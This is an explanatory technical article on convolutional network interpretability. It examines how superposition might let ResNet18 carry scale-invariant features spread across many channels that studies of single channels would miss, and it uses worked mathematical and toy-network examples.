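# How superposition can hide scale-equivariant features from single-channel studies

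## Features, channels and scale equivariance

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. It has to give a dog the same label whether the dog fills the picture or takes up one corner of it. It could do this by detecting a pattern separately at several sizes and merging the detections. Researchers have looked for this arrangement in trained networks by inspecting small components one at a time.

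*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) reports that some components of ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier of everyday photographs, respond to one pattern at both a small and a large size. Longon calls the findings tentative and cautions that the method may miss more features of this kind, which might exist in a layer's whole population of neurons, "obscured by superposition". In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. If ResNet18 stores features this way, a layer could contain a feature that responds to a pattern regardless of its size but is not visible in any single component. Longon did not test this possibility. Judging how serious it is, and what evidence could settle it, requires distinguishing some terms that are easy to confuse.

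### What a layer contains

The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights, 3 × 3 in most of ResNet18. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath and adds up the products, then repeats this at the next position. For an image f and a filter ψ, the result at position s is

[f ⋆ ψ](s) = Σₓ f(x) ψ(x − s).

*Deep Scale-spaces* (Worrall and Welling, 2019) describes convolution as the set of inner products between the image and every shifted copy of the filter. The paper notes that this operation is properly named correlation, though deep learning calls it "convolution". After the convolution, most layers apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

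A layer applies many filters, and its output is easiest to picture as a block of numbers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) uses a block with two sides for horizontal and vertical position in the image and a third for the filter. Each cell is the activation of one **neuron**. A **channel** is the slice containing all the neurons that apply the same filter, one for each image position. The activation vector at a single position has one number per channel.

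People study channels because a layer has far fewer channels than neurons. ResNet18, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), has four stages. The first has 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid, and the others have 128, 256 and 512 channels on 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 grids. A first-stage layer therefore has 200,704 neurons but only 64 filters, one per channel. Since the neurons in a channel differ only in position, one can stand in for the rest, and Longon uses the neuron at the centre of the image.

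A **feature** is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a given angle and size. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives the example "this part of the image contains a curve" and admits that the idea is fuzzy. It becomes more definite when we specify where the feature is in the activation vector. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, propose that features correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) across two channels, A and B. If the activations at some position are 3 in A and 4 in B, the feature's strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the direction were (1, 0), the feature would lie along channel A alone, and a plot of that channel would show all of it. With (0.6, 0.8), the same plot shows a 3, which another feature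 that uses channel A could also have produced.

### Equivariance and invariance

Let x be an image, g a transformation such as a shift or a rotation, and f the function that computes a layer's activations. The layer is **equivariant** to g if

f(gx) = g f(x).

On the left, g changes the image before the network processes it. On the right, g changes the activations, and may take quite a different form there. *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* (Jansson and Lindeberg, 2021), which uses the older word "covariance" for equivariance, gives the second transformation its own symbol and requires that it not depend on the input. This condition matters because it is trivial to find an operation that turns the old activations into the new ones for any one image, but equivariance requires a single rule that works for all images.

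Translation is the standard example of equivariance. If a photograph moves to the right, each channel's activation map moves to the right by a corresponding amount, because the network applies the same filter at every position. Pooling and striding, which coarsen the network's grid, can make this match inexact. In the last stage of ResNet18, 7 positions span 224 pixels, so a shift of 32 pixels moves the map by one position, while a shift of 10 pixels has no exact counterpart in the map.

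A function f is **invariant** to g if applying g to the input leaves the response unchanged, so that f(gx) = f(x). Jansson and Lindeberg treat this as the special case of equivariance in which the transformation of the output does nothing. ResNet18 produces approximate invariance to translation near its output, where it averages each channel over all positions. A pattern then contributes about the same amount wherever it was in the image, apart from effects at the borders.

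An example for size is a set of three circle detectors tuned to radii of 5, 10 and 20 pixels. Each gives 3 for a circle of its own radius and 0 for the other two. A circle of radius 5 produces (3, 0, 0). Doubling its radius produces (0, 3, 0), and doubling it again produces (0, 0, 3). Doubling the image's size therefore moves the response along by one place, which is the kind of rule equivariance requires. The rule fails at the end of the row, where a circle of radius 40 produces (0, 0, 0). Rotation doesn't have this problem, because a curve detector turned far enough returns to its starting angle. Worrall and Welling had the same problem when they built a scale-equivariant network. They had to cut off the range of sizes, so equivariance held locally but not globally.

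Circle detectors like these also appear in networks that weren't designed to have them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, report them at many sizes in the classifier InceptionV1, usually with small circles in early layers and large ones in later layers. They don't require the equivariance to be exact, and accept families with a missing member or slightly different wiring. They also say that transformed copies of a neuron are only a special case of equivariance, and that a network could be equivariant in many ways without them. The equation in the example above doesn't require each circle detector to be a single channel, and three directions, each spread over dozens of channels, would also satisfy it.

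### Families, invariant features and size information

Three properties are often called "handling scale". A **scale-equivariant family** is a set of features that detect the same pattern at different sizes, one feature per size. A **scale-invariant feature** responds about equally to one pattern at several sizes. **Scale information** is present when someone can work out an object's size from the layer's activations by any method. The table gives invented responses to a circle at three sizes, and its last column shows a channel that only measures how much of a patch is dark.

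| Circle radius | Family of three detectors | Scale-invariant circle feature | "Dark area" channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| 10 pixels | (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 4 |
| 20 pixels | (0, 0, 3) | 3 | 16 |

The dark-area channel reveals the size of the circle and would also reveal the size of a square, so it carries scale information without detecting circles. The family carries scale information too, since the position of the 3 reveals the radius. The invariant feature by itself does not carry this information. One layer can contain all of these, so we can learn little about whether a layer has a family or an invariant feature from the fact that object size can be read from it.

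Good classification at several sizes is weak evidence as well. Jansson and Lindeberg note that computer vision researchers sometimes use "scale invariance" to mean only that a system can handle objects of varying size. They reserve the term for an output that does not change when the input is rescaled, which is the useful sense here.

Adding the responses of the family's three detectors gives the invariant feature. The sum is 3 for every circle in the table, because enlarging the circle changes which detector responds but not the total. For circles between the tuned sizes, the sum depends on how much the detectors overlap. If the two nearest detectors each respond at 1.5 to a circle of radius 7, the sum stays at 3; if each responds at only 1, the sum falls to 2. The detectors also need similar strengths, or the sum will vary with size.

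Jansson and Lindeberg prove an idealised version of this. Their network runs identical subnetworks on copies of the image at every scale. They call these subnetworks "scale channels", a different sense of "channel" from the one used here. Rescaling the image shifts the outputs along the scale axis without changing the set of outputs, so their maximum or average stays the same. The proof requires an unlimited range of scales. Ordinary trained networks seem to learn cruder versions without being designed to, and for changes other than size as well. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe how InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, then combines the two into units that respond to either, a pattern they call "unioning over cases".

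### Why enlarging an image is not reversible

Size is harder to experiment with than position or angle because resizing an image on a pixel grid cannot be undone.

Longon enlarges an image by cutting out the central 112 × 112 pixels and stretching them to 224 × 224 by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. The crop discards the border, which is three quarters of the picture, and shrinking the result cannot restore it. The stretch quadruples the number of pixels without adding detail, so a small circle enlarged this way has a softer edge than a circle that was already large in the photograph.

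Shrinking an image loses detail. Keeping every eighth pixel in each direction retains one pixel in 64 and causes aliasing, in which fine patterns turn into coarse ones that were never in the scene. Worrall and Welling give the usual remedy, which is to blur the image before subsampling it, so that the small image is f_small(x) = [G ∗ f](8x), where G is the blur. The blur prevents aliasing by permanently removing the fine patterns, so anyone who wants to enlarge the result must invent the missing detail. They therefore consider only shrinking. In their terms, scalings of pixel images form a semigroup, a collection of operations that can be chained together but not necessarily undone, whereas rotations form a group, in which every operation has an inverse.

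Jansson and Lindeberg treat scaling as a group, but their theory concerns continuous images of unlimited extent, where halving an image's size exactly undoes doubling it. For images made of pixels, they expect good results only when the resolution is high enough and the object is away from the image boundary.

The equation f(gx) = g f(x) still makes sense for an operation that cannot be reversed, but tests of it are harder to interpret. When an experimenter enlarges an image and a detector's response falls, the cause may be the new size, the missing border or the softened texture.

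### The residual block

ResNet18 can combine detections of different sizes because each of its blocks adds its input to its result. He et al. write this as y = F(x) + x, where x is the input and F is the computation inside the block, which consists of two convolutions with a ReLU between them. They introduced this addition to make deep networks easier to train, not to handle differences in scale.

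Longon names three points in a block. **In** is the bypassed input, **Pre** is the block's own output before the sum, and **Post** is the result:

Post = ReLU(In + Pre).

PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, the implementation that Longon used, follows the same order. The block applies a convolution, a batch normalisation (which rescales each channel), a ReLU, a second convolution and a second batch normalisation to produce Pre. It then adds In and applies the final ReLU. When a block changes the number of channels, In is the block's input after a small conversion step.

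The block adds In and Pre channel by channel and position by position, so channel 17 of In is added only to channel 17 of Pre. Suppose channel 17 responds to small circles at In and to large circles at Pre. Channel 17 at Post can then respond equally to both, which makes a family of two features into one scale-invariant feature. For example, if In is 3 and Pre is 0 for the small circle, and the reverse is true for the large one, Post is 3 for both. This also requires Pre to stay near zero for the small circle. If Pre were −4 there, Post would be ReLU(3 − 4) = 0, and the feature would not be scale-invariant.

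Longon assumes that the small copy is at In and the large one at Pre, because a neuron at In depends on a smaller area of the image. Two 3 × 3 convolutions separate the two points, so in a block that keeps its grid size, a neuron at Pre depends on a 5 × 5 patch of positions at In. The difference disappears in deep blocks because both areas already cover the whole image.

So far the feature has lain along one channel, but the sum also combines features spread over several. For any direction d across the channels, the strength of d in In + Pre is its strength in In plus its strength in Pre. Before the final ReLU, which acts on each channel separately, a small-circle direction and a large-circle direction spread over forty channels would combine just as the two halves of channel 17 do, if both used the same channels in the same proportions. Someone comparing channel 17 of In with channel 17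 of Pre could easily miss this.

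## How a layer can store more features than it has neurons

A network with more features to represent than channels would have a reason to spread its features over many channels. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) propose superposition as an explanation for **polysemantic neurons**, which respond to several unrelated features. Researchers had speculated about superposition in earlier papers, and Elhage and colleagues trained small networks in which they could observe it directly.

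### Activations as a sum of feature directions

At a single image position, a layer with m channels has m neurons. Let h be their activation vector, and let f = (f₁, …, f_d) hold the values of d features, with 0 meaning that a feature is absent. The hypothesis takes the activations to be a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

Each direction wᵢ has one entry per channel and is a column of the matrix W. The activations must be linear in the feature values, but a feature value, such as the presence of a dog's ear, can be a highly nonlinear function of the image.

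Suppose a layer has two channels and three features, whose directions have length 1 and point 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The activations here can be negative, as they can at Pre in ResNet18. If feature 1 has the value 2 and the others are absent, h = (2, 0). A **readout** is a function that recovers a feature's value from the activations, and the simplest one takes the inner product of h with the feature's own direction. It gives the correct value of 2 for feature 1, but it gives −1 for features 2 and 3, which are absent. Substituting the sum for h shows where the false values come from:

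wᵢ · h = fᵢ (wᵢ · wᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ).

The first term is the feature's own value if wᵢ has length 1. The other terms are **interference**. Each other feature adds its value multiplied by its overlap with wᵢ, which is the inner product of the two directions. In the example, the overlap is −0.5 for each pair.

Interference would vanish if all the directions were orthogonal, but a space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually orthogonal directions. With more features than that, some must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give the minimum total for d directions of length 1:

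Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m.

The bound follows from the eigenvalues of WᵀW, the matrix that contains the inner products between all pairs of directions. Its diagonal has d ones, so its eigenvalues sum to d, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries. This sum is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, which gives m(d/m)² = d²/m. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of d leaves a lower bound of d²/m − d. For three features in two dimensions the minimum is 1.5, and the 120° arrangement reaches it.

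A wide layer can spread this total over many small overlaps. By the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues also give, the largest overlap is at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). This minimum is about 0.09 for 128 features in the 64 channels of ResNet18's first stage, and about 0.03 for 1,024 features in the 512 channels of its last. Training may not find an arrangement that good, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of features present at once is a stricter limit, because their interference adds up. Ten features with the value 1, each overlapping an absent eleventh by 0.09, could produce a false reading of 0.9.

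### What small networks learn

To find out whether training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues generated artificial features. Each one is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the d features into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

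L = Σ_f Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − fᵢ′)².

Both settings imitate properties of real images. Most positions in a photograph contain no curve and no dog's head, so those features are sparse. A floppy-ear detector is important to a classifier that must distinguish many dog breeds, while another feature may barely improve its accuracy.

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version of the network without the final ReLU always kept the five most important features, gave each its own dimension and dropped the other fifteen. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, it began to store more than five, overlapping the less important ones first, and at high sparsity every feature overlapped with others. A smaller network with five features and two dimensions stored two features at zero sparsity, four at 80% sparsity (as two pairs, with the features in each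 pair pointing in opposite directions), and all five at 90%, arranged as a pentagon.

The loss explains why the ReLU makes the difference. For the network without it, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (wⱼ · wᵢ)².

The first sum penalises features that the network leaves out, and the second penalises interference. Under this loss, representing more features than there are dimensions never helps. With the ReLU, if only feature i is active, with value 1, the interference penalty becomes Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)². When the bias is zero, a negative overlap adds no penalty, because the ReLU turns the false reading into zero. In the 120° example, the readings 2, −1 and −1 become 2, 0 and 0, the correct values. A slightly negative bias removes small positive interference in the same way, though it also shrinks the true value.

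This works only if features seldom occur together. If all three features in the example have the value 2, their directions cancel and h = (0, 0). An input with no features gives the same activation, so no readout can distinguish the two inputs.

How rare features must be for superposition to help depends on the model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) assigns each feature a capacity between 0 and 1, roughly the fraction of a dimension it has to itself, and the capacities sum to at most m. Many features get either no capacity or a full dimension, depending on their importance. Shi and colleagues report a threshold from the paper's quadratic model, which assumes independent features with a mean of zero. Sharing a dimension can help only if the ratio E[f⁴]/E[f²]², which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare large values, exceeds 3. A feature that equals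 +1 or −1 with total probability p, and is otherwise 0, has a ratio of 1/p, so it passes the threshold if it is present less than a third of the time.

When Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups with regular shapes. A feature has half a dimension in an opposite pair, two thirds in a triangle, three quarters in a tetrahedron and two fifths in a pentagon. They suspect that these shapes are partly peculiar to their toy model, and the quadratic model tends to produce one large block of overlapping features instead. The basic effect is better supported, because researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the main results, although the Redwood group found that the conditions for superposition changed considerably with the activation function.

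Features in real images are also correlated, and correlations affected how the toy networks arranged features. The networks gave orthogonal directions to features that always occurred together, when there were enough dimensions, and opposite directions to features that never occurred together. A scale-equivariant family could contain both kinds of relation. Circles of radius 5 and 20 rarely share a centre, so their detectors would seldom respond together. Detectors for radii of 5 and 10, however, might both respond to a circle of radius 7. If the toy results carried over, widely separated sizes would be more likely to share dimensions than neighbouring ones. Elhage and colleagues say that equivariant features would be an interesting case for this analysis, but they do not carry it out.

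### The readout decides what is recoverable

Whether a layer "contains" a feature depends partly on the kind of readout allowed. Shi and colleagues show this with two features stored in a single dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores their difference, h = f₁ − f₂.

A ReLU readout recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). It is correct when neither feature is present and when only one is. When both are present, h = 0 and the readout misses both, which happens with probability p². The usual score is R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains. Since the variance of each feature is p(1 − p),

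R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

The score is 0.89 when each feature is present 10% of the time and 0.99 when each is present 1% of the time. It approaches 1 as the features become sparser.

The best linear readout scores 1/2 no matter how sparse the features are. If each feature has variance v, h has variance 2v, and the covariance of f₁ with h is v. The best linear score is the squared correlation, v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2. The score is limited because every appearance of feature 2 also moves the linear estimate of feature 1.

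Researchers often test for a feature in a real layer by fitting a linear function to the activations. A mediocre score could mean that the layer carries little information about the feature or, as in this example, that it carries almost all of the information in a form that a linear function cannot recover.

The number of channels a layer needs, its width, also depends on the type of readout. Let d be the total number of features and k the largest number active at once. If a single linear function must recover every feature for every combination of up to k active features, the required width grows roughly as k², ignoring logarithmic factors, according to a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues reported by Shi and colleagues. For each input, a sparse readout instead looks for a small set of active features that would explain the activations. With suitable feature directions, it needs a width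 of only about k log(d/k). Doubling k therefore roughly quadruples the required width for the linear readout and roughly doubles it for the sparse one. In both cases, the required width grows only logarithmically with d.

In ResNet18, the next layer reads features through a linear convolution followed by batch normalisation and a ReLU, which does more than a linear readout but far less than a search. Shi and colleagues give no general width for this case, because it depends on the activation function and on which features occur together. An analyst with a sparse readout could in principle recover features that the next layer cannot use.

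### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, since features that outnumber the neurons have to share them. Several other causes can also make a neuron respond to both cat faces and car fronts, so finding such a neuron does not show that the layer has run out of dimensions.

Rotation is the simplest way to make neurons polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features lie along two channels, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each channel now responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. The inner product of the directions is still zero, so the features do not interfere, and the layer has exactly as many features as dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates this with equal numbers of features and neurons, where the neurons are polysemantic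 only because the feature directions do not line up with them. A rotated feature can be as hard to see in a single channel as a superposed one, and distinguishing the two cases requires examining the feature directions.

Redundancy is another cause of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that noise during training can push a network to encode the same feature in several neurons. One source of noise is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. In the paper's own experiments, dropout reduced superposition by the paper's measure. Dropout may therefore encourage polysemantic neurons and still leave a network with fewer features in superposition.

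A neuron can also become polysemantic by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron. Random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for two features, and regularisation or noise then kept them there. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes the mathematical version of the result, in which a constant fraction of features end up sharing neurons this way even when there are more neurons than features.

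A polysemantic neuron is therefore not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues say that features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and one readout recovers each feature to a stated accuracy. They separately count the recoverable features per dimension, and only a count above one shows that the layer holds more features than neurons.

### Why ReLU favours single channels

Without an elementwise operation such as a ReLU, a layer's channels would have no special status, because we could rotate all the feature directions, reverse the rotation in the next layer's weights, and get the same outputs. In the toy model this follows from (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW for any rotation O. A ReLU prevents this because it acts on each channel separately. It turns the vector (3, −4) into (3, 0), which has length 3, but if we first rotate the vector to (5, 0), the ReLU leaves it with length 5.

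Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture singles out the channel axes. They give convolutional layers as an example. Their counterexample is the residual stream of a transformer, where no elementwise function acts on the running sum. ResNet18 differs because each block ends by applying a ReLU to In + Pre.

A privileged basis gives a network some reason to align features with channels. The ReLU can threshold a feature cleanly if the feature has its own channel, but in a shared channel it clips the sum of several features. To see how strong this effect is, Elhage and colleagues moved a ReLU into the compressed layer, so that h = ReLU(Wf), and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were present 4% of the time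 or less, every neuron was polysemantic and each feature occupied one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. At frequencies in between, both kinds of neuron appeared in the same network.

"Toy Models of Superposition" acknowledges a weakness in that experiment. The hidden ReLU had no useful job, and a network with a bias in the hidden layer would shift its activations into the positive range, where a ReLU does nothing. A further experiment therefore trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which does need a ReLU, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 100 features and 40 neurons, the result was similar. Each neuron served one feature when features were common, and all the neurons were highly polysemantic when each feature was present 0.1% of the time. This also showed that a network can compute with superposed features as well as store them, which is relevant here because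 a network that merges detections of different sizes would have to do some computing.

Many neurons in these networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while their weaker activations came from a mix of features. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most would conclude that it represented only the main feature.

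A ReLU adds a further constraint because it leaves no negative activations. A feature that can occur by itself must therefore have a direction with no negative entries. The inner product of two such directions is a sum of non-negative products, one per channel, so it is zero only if every product is zero, which means the two features share no channel. For example, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) share the middle channel and have an inner product of 0.48.

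At Post, two features of this kind that share a channel therefore always interfere positively, and a ReLU readout can remove positive interference only with a negative bias. The 45° rotation is also unavailable, because one of the rotated directions has a negative entry. Features can still be spread out and orthogonal if they use separate sets of channels, but m features can have m orthogonal directions only if each uses a single channel. This constraint doesn't apply at Pre, which comes before the final ReLU, or to a feature that never occurs by itself and only lowers activations that other features have raised.

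Even at Post, feature directions can overlap when the layer has no more features than channels. For example, two features in two channels could have directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their overlap is 0.96, but a linear readout can still separate them. The weights (2.86, −2.14) recover the first feature's value with no contribution from the second, apart from rounding error. A polysemantic channel after a ReLU is better evidence of overlapping directions than one before it, but it does not establish how many features the layer has.

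### Evidence from trained networks

Nobody knows the true features of a trained network in advance, so the evidence that such networks use superposition is indirect. Elhage and colleagues list several observations that agree with their toy models, though they call it very unclear how far their results generalise. Real networks contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as neurons with one clear meaning. In InceptionV1 the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, as one would expect if deeper layers detect rarer things. These observations support the hypothesis, but they are all about polysemantic neurons, which could have other causes.

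According to Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found neurons in early layers of the Pythia language models that responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated word sequences. For one compound word, adding the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other combinations observed in the study. A feature in superposition should behave this way, because a combination of neurons identifies it but no single neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons, and the apparent feature might be a conjunction of finer ones.

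If features point in roughly random directions in a layer of width m, their squared overlaps average 1/m. Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss should then fall in proportion to 1/m. In openly available language models, they found that the loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted value of 1. The agreement is suggestive, but the analysis treats each word fragment in the vocabulary as one feature and examines only the final layer, which scores the next word. It does not directly test intermediate layers, where a vision researcher would look for features that detect circles of different sizes.

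Much of the evidence for superposition in vision networks, including ResNet18, comes from adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause a wrong answer. Superposition could explain them, because small changes to many overlapping features can add up to a large false signal in one readout. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be a main cause of adversarial examples in general. They report that a sparse autoencoder, a wide network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions, reconstructs ResNet18's activations more accurately when the network is more robust. Reconstruction accuracy is at best a proxy for superposition, since other differences between the networks could also affect it.

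Bereska and colleagues tried to measure superposition more directly. They take the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder, compute each one's share pᵢ of the total activation, and convert the shares into an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The degree of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. If 128 directions share the activation equally in a layer with 64 neurons, F is 128 and the ratio is 2. In toy models, where the right answer is known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94. Networks trained on small algorithmic tasks had ratios of about 1 or less, which suggests that superposition is not universal.

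Their results on robustness conflict with a simple version of Gorton and Lewis's argument. Training a network to resist attacks raised the effective number of features when the task was easy and the network had capacity to spare, but lowered it when the task was hard or capacity was tight. The pattern held in several architectures, including ResNet-18, on the small images of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The count also depends on the autoencoder, and goes up if the autoencoder splits one of the network's features into two learned directions, even though the network has not changed. Shi and colleagues conclude that no one has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from superposition and how much from rotation or redundancy.

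## How a scale-invariant feature can be missing from every channel

If a small and a large copy of a pattern use the same combination of channels, a block of ResNet18 could merge them into a scale-invariant feature that no single channel shows.

### Adding two copies along one direction

Let v be a direction of length 1 across the channels. Suppose In carries the small copy of a pattern along v with strength s, and Pre carries the large copy along the same v with strength l. Call whatever else the two points carry r₁ and r₂:

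In = s v + r₁, Pre = l v + r₂.

Reading the sum along v gives

v · (In + Pre) = s + l + v · (r₁ + r₂).

The last term is interference from other features. Without it, the small copy (s = 1, l = 0) and the large copy (s = 0, l = 1) both give 1, which makes the readout scale-invariant.

This derivation also holds when v is not a single channel. If v has equal entries in k channels and zeros elsewhere, each entry is 1/√k, because the squares must sum to 1. For k = 25, a feature value of 1 raises each of the 25 channels by only 0.2. The readout multiplies each of these responses by 0.2 and adds them up, which restores the value of 1. Deleting one of the 25 channels would still leave 0.96.

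A channel can hide a feature when it also responds to other features. A weak response alone doesn't hide it. If channel 17 carried 0.2 of the feature and nothing else, the images that excited it most would still show the pattern at both sizes, since multiplying every response by 0.2 doesn't change their order. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate that if a neuron mixes n uncorrelated features equally, its correlation with any one of them is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features.

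Suppose a layer has m channels and d features, and each feature is spread evenly over k channels. The average channel then carries n = dk/m features, and its correlation with any one of them is about √(m/(dk)). With 128 channels and 256 features spread over 25 channels each, n is 50 and the correlation is 0.14, so one channel explains about 2% of a feature's variance. With only 128 features, each could have its own channel, but if each were still spread over 25 channels, the correlation would be only 0.2.

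### What the ReLU after the sum does

In a block that keeps its number of channels, In is the output of the previous block and has already passed through a ReLU. So if the pattern can occur by itself, v has no negative entries. A large copy that Pre writes along v has none either, so the final ReLU leaves the sum unchanged.

In can have negative entries in a block that changes the number of channels, because there it comes straight from a batch normalisation. Suppose v = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The ReLU turns this vector into (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and the readout along v falls from 1 to 0.5. The drop is the same for both sizes, so the feature is weaker but still scale-invariant.

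As in a single channel, a negative response at Pre to the small copy does more harm. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024), an earlier study of the same network, found many channels in which Pre was negative for the image that In preferred. This could be a way of erasing the input feature, although the evidence for that was mixed. The same could happen along a direction spread across channels, in which case the block would only partly merge the two sizes.

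### When the copies use different directions

Suppose instead that In writes the small copy along u and Pre writes the large copy along w, where both have length 1 and their overlap is c = u · w. A readout along u gives 1 for the small copy and c for the large one. A readout halfway between the two directions treats them equally and gives

√((1 + c)/2)

for each. This is 1 when the directions coincide and 0.71 when they are orthogonal.

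In the orthogonal case, the sum keeps the two features separate, so Post contains a scale-equivariant family of two features. The scale-invariant response first appears when the next layer combines them. Comparing each channel at In with the same channel at Pre would miss this family even if each feature occupied a single channel, because the small copy might be in channel 3 and the large copy in channel 7.

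A shared direction gives the next layer a stronger response for a readout of the same length, so training may favor it but won't necessarily produce it. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues (2024), which found that the directions of some features in an 18-layer model drifted from layer to layer. Whether In and Pre write copies of a pattern along the same direction in ResNet18 has to be measured.

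### An illustration with two channels and three features

This example uses invented numbers. A block has two channels and three features, A, B and C. Each image contains at most one of these features, with strength 1. Pre responds only to large A, and In responds to small A, B and C.

| Image | In | Pre | Post (h₁, h₂) | ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small A | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.41 |
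| Large A | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.41 |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| None of them | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Someone studying channel 1 would first find the image that excites it most at In. This is B, which gives 1, while small A gives 0.71, so a feature visualization (an image optimised to excite the channel) would show B. They would then enlarge B and check whether channel 1 responds at Pre. It doesn't, because Pre has no detector for large B, so the channel fails this test. Channel 2 fails in the same way with C. Yet the readout in the last column gives 0.41 for A at both sizes and 0 for B and C.

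The next layer could compute this readout with a single filter that has a weight of 1 on each channel, followed by a batch normalisation that subtracts 1 and a ReLU. The constant and the ReLU are both necessary. The direction of A is 0.71 times the direction of B plus 0.71 times the direction of C, so a purely linear readout that gives 0 for B and C must also give 0 for A. Subtracting 1 separates A from B and C but gives −1 for an image with none of the three, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the next layer did give this readout its own channel, studying that channel would reveal A. However, the channel would be in the first convolution inside a block, which is not one of the three points that Longon examined.

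The failure also depends on which image the test starts from. Image A is the large image that excites channel 1 most at Pre. Shrinking it raises the channel's response at In from 0 to 0.71, so a test that started from Pre would detect an effect. Longon required channels to pass such a shrinking test as well as the enlarging test. Channel 1 would even pass the other main check, which is that Post responds about equally to the images that most excite the channel at In and Pre. Its responses are 1 and 0.71, a ratio of 1.41, and the limit is 1.5.

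Adding two more features would make the shrinking test fail too. Suppose Pre also writes a feature D as (1, 0) and a feature E as (0, 1), and In does not respond to either at any size. Channel 1 now responds most strongly to B at In and to D at Pre. Neither enlarging B nor shrinking D reveals A, but the readout still gives 0.41 for A at both sizes and 0 for each of the other features alone.

A real visualization may reveal more than this, because an optimised image can contain more than one feature. An image containing both B and small A would excite channel 1 more than B alone. Enlarging that image would also enlarge A, so Pre could respond. The feature is easiest to miss when B completely dominates the visualization.

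### Why the features must be sparse

The example assumed one feature per image. If B and C appear together, Post is (1, 1) and the readout gives 1, a false A stronger than the true one. This happens because the readout works like an AND gate, responding when both channels are active. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that uses the same threshold deliberately, giving each neuron a bias of −1 so that it responds only when at least two of its inputs are active.

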